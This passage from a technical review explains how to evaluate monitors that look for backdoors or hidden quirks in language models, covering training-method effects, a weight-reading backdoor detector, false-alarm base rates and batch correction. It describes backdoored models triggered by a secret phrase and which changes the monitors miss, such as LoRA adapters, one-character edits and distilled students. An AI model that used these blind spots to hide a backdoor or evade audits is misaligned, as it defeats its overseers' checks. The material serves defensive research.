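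That is twice the chance level, but GLM-5.3 also scored 29 per cent on control networks that had random weights or had learned from shuffled labels. A control network has no correct answer, so Varam and colleagues scored each reply against each of the three real tasks and took the average. Naming any real task earned a third of a point, so GLM-5.3 would score 29 per cent by naming one in seven of the eight control attempts. A language model that ruled out the decoys from the description alone and guessed among the three real tasks would score about 33 per cent on the real networks too. The result is therefore no evidence that GLM-5.3 read the task from the weights, although so few attempts could easily miss a slight ability to do so.

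### One behaviour, seven training methods

A monitor can pass every null comparison and still miss a behaviour that a developer trained in an unfamiliar way. Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the training method matters, using 61 models built on two small base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. They trained the three harmless quirks described earlier in seven ways:

- SFT on conversations that show the quirk, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.
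- SFT on synthetic documents that describe or imply the quirk, alone or mixed.
- DPO on pairs of answers, alone or mixed.
- Integrated DPO, which works the quirk into less than 2.5 per cent of the data for the model's original DPO stage.

Szablewski and colleagues matched models with the same quirk so that they showed it at similar rates, about 30 per cent for the false baking facts, 12 per cent for Italian food and 75 per cent for submarines. They excluded the submarine models trained on documents because an investigator could sometimes guess the quirk from those models' answers to unrelated prompts.

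The next table shows the remaining OLMo submarine models. The last column gives the total probability of the quirk-related tokens among the 100 most likely tokens, computed by applying the logit lens to the activation difference in the model's final layer.

| Training method | Answers that mention submarines | Probability of related tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 |
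| DPO, alone | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| SFT on conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| SFT on conversations, alone | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The models showed the target behavior almost equally often, but the strength of the trace varied by a factor of 20. For Italian food, by contrast, the same measurement was highest for mixed DPO, at 0.010, and below 0.0002 for both kinds of SFT on conversations.

Szablewski and colleagues also used activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Another language model read the descriptions and tried to name the quirk. It succeeded 41.1 per cent of the time on average, but only 10.8 per cent for integrated DPO. As a null comparison, they checked how often the guesses about models with one quirk matched a different quirk. This happened at most 6.4 per cent of the time in one of the two layers they used and never in the other.

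Quirks were even harder to detect when a model learned them from another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 such students, each from a different base model than its teacher's to avoid subliminal learning. The students showed the quirks about as often as the models they were matched to, but the oracles succeeded only 16.3 per cent of the time with students of trained teachers, and 5.6 per cent when the teacher was trained with DPO. One possible reason is that students never see the unnatural text that taught the teacher its quirk.

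The choice of base model and the source of the training data also affected detection. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the oracles, it made the quirk much harder to detect twice, made it much easier twice and made little difference four times.

Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between methods are not just run-to-run noise. But the researchers tested this only on the baking quirk, which was hard to detect, so the scores had little room to vary. The experiment crossed quirks with methods but usually had only one run per combination. The researchers also suspect that the models differed in ways the matching did not capture.

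Even so, a detection rate measured on one training method can't be assumed to hold for another. A test should include the training method among its crossed factors and report a separate rate for each method. Szablewski and colleagues recommend building test models in many ways and never treating the result for a single model as meaningful.

### A test with hundreds of clean models

False alarms are easier to measure than missed detections because clean models are easy to make, but few tests include enough clean models. Bulut's *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, from November 2026, is an exception. Whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase, the backdoored models wrote code that sent web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

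A script subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and produces a one-page list of the tokens the change affects most. It also counts how many clean reference models show the same effect. GPT-6 Astra then reads the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and estimates the probability that the fine-tuned model does something else that affects security. An estimate above 50 per cent counts as an alarm.

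Bulut fixed the prompt, the threshold and the success criteria before building the test models, which were versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters.

| Test models | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Backdoored, all weights trained | 40 of 47 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Clean, ".invalid" in a third of the web tasks | 2 of 320 |
| Clean, ".invalid" in every task with the secret phrase | 3 of 320 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 |

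The detection rate was 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 73 to 96 per cent. Bulut resampled whole seeds because several backdoored models shared a seed. The 320 clean models each had their own seed and data. The false alarm rate on these models was 2.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 4.07 per cent.

Training length can't easily explain the detections. The amount of ordinary coding data varied among both clean and backdoored models, so training took between about 225 and 1,350 steps in both groups. Each backdoored model had three clean partners with the same seed and the same amount of data, and none of the partners of the 40 detected models caused an alarm. The detection rate fell from 15 of 16 with the least ordinary data to 11 of 16 with the most. But more data meant both a smaller share of poisoned examples and more steps, so the experiment can't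 separate their effects.

The clean models with ".invalid" in their training answers were meant to show whether the monitor reacts to the word or to the hidden rule. They learned to use ".invalid" only when the task asked for it. The word appeared on only 2 of the 736 pages for these models, so their low alarm rates are less reassuring than they look. The base model already used ".invalid" correctly when asked, so training probably had little to change. As Bulut notes, the comparison tests the page more than the language model that reads it.

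As a better check of the evidence, Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the backdoor. GPT-6 Astra then raised an alarm for none of the 47 models, compared with 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows.

The monitor did much worse on changes it was not designed for. It caught 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to another new ending, but only 6 of 15 that added a request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It caught none of the adapters, although they had learned the backdoor. When GPT-6 Astra instead read a comparison of the two models' predictions on six example tasks, it caught 41 of the 48.

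All the reference models had the same hyperparameters and the same kind of training tasks as the models under test, and Bulut did not try references from another recipe. The 2.2 per cent false alarm rate was therefore measured for only one recipe. It could be much higher for an unfamiliar recipe, since two of Khilar's clean models caused false alarms only because they had trained at a lower learning rate.

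A threshold that works on one set of models can also fail on another. A simple script that read the same pages wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean models, or 8 per cent. With the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 17 of 27 clean models in a small test on the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of those 27 and caught all nine backdoored models.

### What an alarm is worth

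The chance that an alarm is true also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that one update in 1,000 has a backdoor like Bulut's, and that an organization checks 100,000 updates. At the measured rates, the monitor will catch about 85 of the 100 backdoored updates and wrongly flag about 2,185 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are true is

85 / (85 + 2,185) = 0.037,

or about 4 per cent. If the false alarm rate is really 4.07 per cent, the top of Bulut's range, only 2 per cent of the alarms are true.

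For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.085 per cent. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* clean models, an investigator can be 95 per cent confident that its false alarm rate is below about 3/*n*, so demonstrating a rate this low would take about 3,500 clean models with no false alarms. The crossed collection is the right size for finding out what a monitor responds to, but it is much too small for measuring rare errors, because its 24 harmless runs could show only that the rate is below about 12 per cent.

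An alarm that is probably false can still be worth following up. The comparison of predictions flagged 39 of the 40 backdoored models that GPT-6 Astra had caught from the weights, and 1 of 160 clean models. If the two checks' false alarms are independent, about 86 per cent of the updates flagged by both would have a backdoor. This estimate is optimistic, because the same language model read both pages and one false alarm in 160 gives only a rough measure of the rate.

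### Correcting a single new model

An auditor may want to correct a suspect model's measurements before giving them to the monitor, but has only one model, whose objective and batch are both unknown. Doctors face the same problem when they test one patient at a time. Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek (2014), in *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis*, adapted SVA to this situation by learning the correction from a training set and keeping it fixed:

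1. Run SVA on the training set, where the groups are known. This estimates the hidden factors *Z*, each feature's response α to them, and a weight for each feature. The weight is the probability that the feature responds to the hidden factors but not to the group.
2. Subtract *Z*α from the training data and train a classifier on the result.
3. Add the new sample to the original table, multiply each feature by its fixed weight, and repeat the singular value decomposition. This gives the new sample's value *z* for each hidden factor.
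4. Subtract *z*α from the new sample, using the fixed α, and apply the classifier.

In the earlier gene example, the control gene reads 5 in batch 1 and 8 in batch 2. The gene of interest reads 10 in group A and 14 in group B, and batch 2 adds 10 to either reading. Suppose a new patient's readings are 6.5 for the control gene and 19 for the gene of interest. The control gene is halfway between the batches, so *z* is 0.5. Subtracting half the batch effect, which is 5, from 19 leaves 14, so the patient is in group B.

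In simulations, Parker and colleagues found that the method improved predictions when batch and group were partly correlated in the training set. The benefit shrank when the correlation exceeded 0.85, because SVA could no longer separate batch from group. The method also significantly improved predictions in five of nine real gene-expression studies, in one case raising accuracy from 61 to 69 per cent. The other four studies showed no detectable change.

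In each real study, the "new" samples were a random half of the original data, so they probably came from the same batches as the training half. This is like testing a monitor on models trained with familiar recipes and new seeds. An auditor could use the crossed collection as the training set and the suspect as the new sample, but the correction would be reliable only if the suspect's recipe affected the features the same way the collection's recipes do.

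### When to give no verdict

Suppose a third batch raises the control gene by 3 units, as batch 2 does, but raises the gene of interest by 14 instead of 10. A patient from group A now has readings of 8 and 24. The frozen correction sets *z* to 1 and subtracts 10, which leaves 14 and wrongly places the patient in group B. A group B patient from batch 2 would have the same readings, so no calculation on these two genes could reveal the mistake. For a monitor, the third batch corresponds to a training method missing from the reference collection.

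A monitor should therefore be able to withhold a verdict. If the developer's records show that the suspect model came from DPO and all the reference models came from SFT, the suspect lies outside the overlap and no further test is necessary. The monitor should then withhold a verdict, as Bridgeford and colleagues' method for brain scans does.

Without records, the auditor can check whether the corrected suspect resembles any reference model. To set a threshold, the auditor holds out each combination of optimizer and length in turn, corrects its runs using the others, and records how far they remain from the nearest objective's average. If the suspect is further away than all of them, the monitor gives no verdict. With only six combinations the threshold is rough, since a suspect from a similar recipe would be further away than all six about one time in seven. A suspect can also pass by coincidence,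 like the patient from the third batch, though this is less likely with thousands of features than with two.

The script's main table was empty for all 48 of Bulut's adapters because it covers a part of the model that they leave unchanged. GPT-6 Astra raised no alarm, so the test counted each backdoored adapter as a miss. A monitor that could decline to give a verdict would have done so here, and the auditor would have known to try the comparison of predictions instead.

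The investigator can test this ability on the held-out recipes by counting correct verdicts, wrong verdicts and cases with no verdict. The investigator must report the share of models that receive a verdict alongside the accuracy, because a monitor that never gives a verdict makes no mistakes.
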